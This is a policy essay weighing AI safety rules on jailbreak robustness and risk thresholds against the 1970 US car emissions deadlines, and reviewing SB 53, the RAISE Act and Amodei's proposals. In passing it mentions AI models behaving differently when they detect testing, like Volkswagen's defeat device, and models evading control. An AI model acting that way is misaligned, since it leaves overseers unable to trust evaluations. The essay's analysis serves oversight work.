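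In December 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90%. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led work on the bill, argued that Congress should decide what public health required and not limit itself to what seemed technically feasible. No manufacturer could yet meet the targets in mass production, and the first deadline applied to cars going on sale in less than four years. Carmakers could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that did not comply.

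| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original deadline, model year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981; the original limit phased in nationally from 1994 |

The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year extension if a manufacturer had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. The EPA refused the first requests in 1972. In February 1973, a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately justified its prediction that the technology would be ready. The judges also worried that a mistaken refusal could disrupt a major industry. Two months later the EPA granted the extension but set interim limits, which were stricter in California.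 Further delays followed, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977.

Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Engineers had worked on them since the 1950s, but carmakers had little reason to pay for them until the law required cleaner exhaust. Honda showed that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalyst, which made it harder for other companies to argue that nobody could comply. The deadline therefore sped up the technology considerably, although the industry met the targets years late.

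The comparison with AI fails first on measurement. Engineers could already collect a car's exhaust and weigh the pollutants in it, so Congress had a unit and a way to test compliance before any car could pass. Intolerable-risk thresholds have no such measurement. A deadline might lead companies to pay for better studies, but it cannot provide data on catastrophes that have not happened or settle how much risk the public should accept.

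Jailbreak robustness is closer to the car example because testers can at least count the hours an attack takes. Unlike a catalytic converter, however, a classifier has to stop people who are looking for ways around it. A 90% cut in car emissions also removes most of the harm, whereas a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts may only delay a persistent attacker. And the EPA could keep a foreign car that failed its test off the American market, while a government can do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

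One of the law's later problems does apply to AI. In 2015 the EPA revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and fully reduced emissions only during the test. AI models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

A demanding deadline could still work for a narrow jailbreak test. Developers made biological safeguards much harder to break once they put money into them, and regulators could use their better results to judge what weaker companies could achieve. A legislature that copied the 1970 law should also allow extensions, as that law did, and set the conditions for them in advance.

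### Five forms of rule

The argument for waiting is much stronger for some rules than for others. The sample clauses below use invented numbers.

| Form of rule | Intolerable-risk threshold | Jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban on an outcome | No developer may release a model that creates an intolerable risk of mass death. | No developer may release a model that anyone can jailbreak. |
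| Numerical performance level | In an approved trial, the model may not raise novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points above that of novices using the tools of 2023. | Five approved testers with 200 hours in total must fail to find a technique that unlocks 75% of a private list of weapons questions, and the model must answer 98% of a matched list of harmless ones. |
| Duty to follow a process | Before release, the developer must define capability tiers, test the model against them and obtain an outside review. | Before release, the developer must have outside experts attack the safeguards and must record its response to each finding. |
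| Duty to detect and repair | Within five days of evidence that a model has reached a tier, the developer must apply that tier's safeguards or restrict access. | Within ten days of receiving a reproducible report of a universal jailbreak, the developer must block it or restrict the affected service. |
| Duty to disclose | The developer must publish its tiers and test results and report any change to them within five days. | The developer must report each universal jailbreak to the regulator within 72 hours. |

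An absolute ban fails most of the four tests of feasibility. Two assessors could disagree about what counts as "intolerable", and they have no measurement precise enough to settle it. A developer could comply by releasing nothing, but one that released a model would not know how much caution was enough. The jailbreak clause is easier to understand, but no developer of a useful general-purpose model knows how to meet it.

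Assessors can agree on the requirement if the law specifies a numerical level, the participants, the tasks and the grading. The threshold clause is still hard to apply because good trials are slow and can give ambiguous results. The jailbreak clause is quicker to test, but the result depends heavily on who does the testing, so the regulator should choose the testers and require the same level of skill from them for every company.

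A duty to follow a process is easier to define and meet. An inspector can check the records to see whether the company did the work, but not whether the model is safe. The work can also become expensive. As Inference Magazine points out, developers could clear early models with cheap quizzes, since a model that failed basic biology questions would clearly be little help with a weapon. Testing a more capable model might require having 100 copies attempt a long task. The developer would still have to decide whether 6 successes, or 60, are enough reason to stop training.

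A requirement to detect and repair jailbreaks within a set time is more promising. The regulator can check when a report arrived, when the developer responded and whether the same technique still works. It should also try close variants, because a developer could block the exact reported prompt and leave the weakness open. Well-funded developers of closed models can probably meet a ten-day limit for many jailbreaks, and they have the option of restricting access for the harder ones. The deadline should run from when anyone sends a reproducible report, since counting only from the company's own discovery would give it a reason not to look. The corresponding threshold clause depends on tiers that the developer or the regulator has already defined, and neither clause works for weights that people have downloaded.

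Disclosure rules do best on all four tests, as long as the law defines what developers must disclose. They are also the rules most likely to achieve little if nobody acts on the information. Developers should share some details, such as a working jailbreak, only with the regulator and other affected developers.

Lawmakers can therefore enact disclosure duties, basic testing duties and repair deadlines before a full standard exists. They have more reason to wait before setting numerical levels, because a badly chosen number could lead to a ban on a harmless model or official approval of a dangerous one.

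### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states have mostly required processes and disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law.

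SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and "material" risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

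These numbers describe only severity, so they do not amount to an intolerable-risk threshold. If one expert put the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, they could not tell from the definition whether either chance was "material". SB 53 also does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition determines which dangers a large developer must cover in its published framework, and the developer chooses its own capability thresholds for them.

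The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

In its current form, the RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January 2027 and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General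 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A regulator can easily check whether a company has registered or missed a deadline. But the 72-hour reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so the public will have little way to check what the state does with them. Neither law sets a level of jailbreak resistance or a deadline for repairs. Their definitions of a critical safety incident mainly cover harm that has occurred, so a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it would generally not count. Legislators could amend the definitions to include such jailbreaks before a robustness standard exists.

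### Amodei's proposals

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the framework, large developers would test their models for these risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator.

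One version of the plan would let an agency act on any of four grounds: missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding that the model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own estimate of risk. Another option would also require the agency to ask a court to impose the penalty.

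A regulator could act almost mechanically when documents are missing, but a finding of "significant risk" depends on the evaluator's judgement because the framework sets no pass mark. Limiting the agency's discretion would make an abrupt order like the one against Fable 5 less likely, but it might also leave the agency powerless if an evaluator was too lenient. Anthropic anticipates that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random.

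In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they include risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory outside testing, and evaluators with "roughly employee-like access". Anthropic has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture this kind of access. It would help with verification because a regulator would no longer have to rely on what the company chose to show it. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

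The government could also block releases, internal use and even training if a model presented an "unacceptable risk". Amodei considers slowing the whole industry by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by blocking models that reach capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that he prefers blocking because it rewards companies for developing safeguards. Amodei also suggests that CAISSI could decide when a pause was necessary.

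This is the clearest recent proposal to combine the two requirements, but like the EU's code, it doesn't specify which safeguards match which capability. Until someone decides that, the word "corresponding" can't be applied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a rival OpenAI plan and found that the threshold definitions and assessor institutions did not exist yet. These are even more important for Amodei's plan, because its evaluator's finding could stop a product, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. CAISSI would also need far more staff and money.

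Another of his principles is easier to specify. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Officials would have to define "significantly", but then they could check the dates in the company's records.

Amodei would let states go beyond federal law in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability gives companies a reason to exceed a weak standard, but compensation cannot undo a catastrophe. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to legislate, but one of the professors Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any such bill.

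### Critics who want firmer limits

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a rule letting companies proceed if they can argue convincingly for safety will fail, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects auditors to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and companies to carry on dangerously with official approval. Blocking releases may also come too late, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

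Westover prefers limits that do not require estimating each model's risk, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies devote at most 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking their figures. They estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

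Compliance with such rules is easier to measure than compliance with a risk threshold, but definitions can still be disputed. An auditor can count hours of computing but must decide whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable counts as safety research. Companies can also game technical measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a developer could make a model's score look worse without losing much ability, for example by building a model that never uses the letter Z. The paper still considers a perplexity limit harder to game than a written safety argument.

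Fixed caps slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. Their supporters accept this because they think the danger is much greater. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. If she is right, a crude limit that officials can enforce now is better than a precise one that arrives too late. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also supports giving the government power to block models. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public interest against their own.

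### Critics who want no limits

One argument against limits is that people would lose the benefits of AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid AI progress depends on investors' momentum, which a pause could destroy for a long time. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. Grace doubts that a pause would last so long, because people would still want the technology if it were valuable.

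Regulation could also do lasting damage even if no one intends a pause. Inference Magazine compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators started from vague principles such as being "precautionary". It says that Britain now regulates radiation about 100 times too strictly and struggles to build a power station within 25 years. Officials can expect blame for accidents but rarely for useful products that never appear, so they may interpret such terms more strictly over time. A Lawfare commentary adds that definitions written for today's AI may not fit later models.

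These arguments are strong against broad bans and open-ended discretion, but weaker against a duty to report a jailbreak or repair it within ten days, which costs much less and does not stop development. A legislature could also make each numerical limit expire after two years unless legislators voted to renew it, so that officials would have to justify the number in light of newer evidence.
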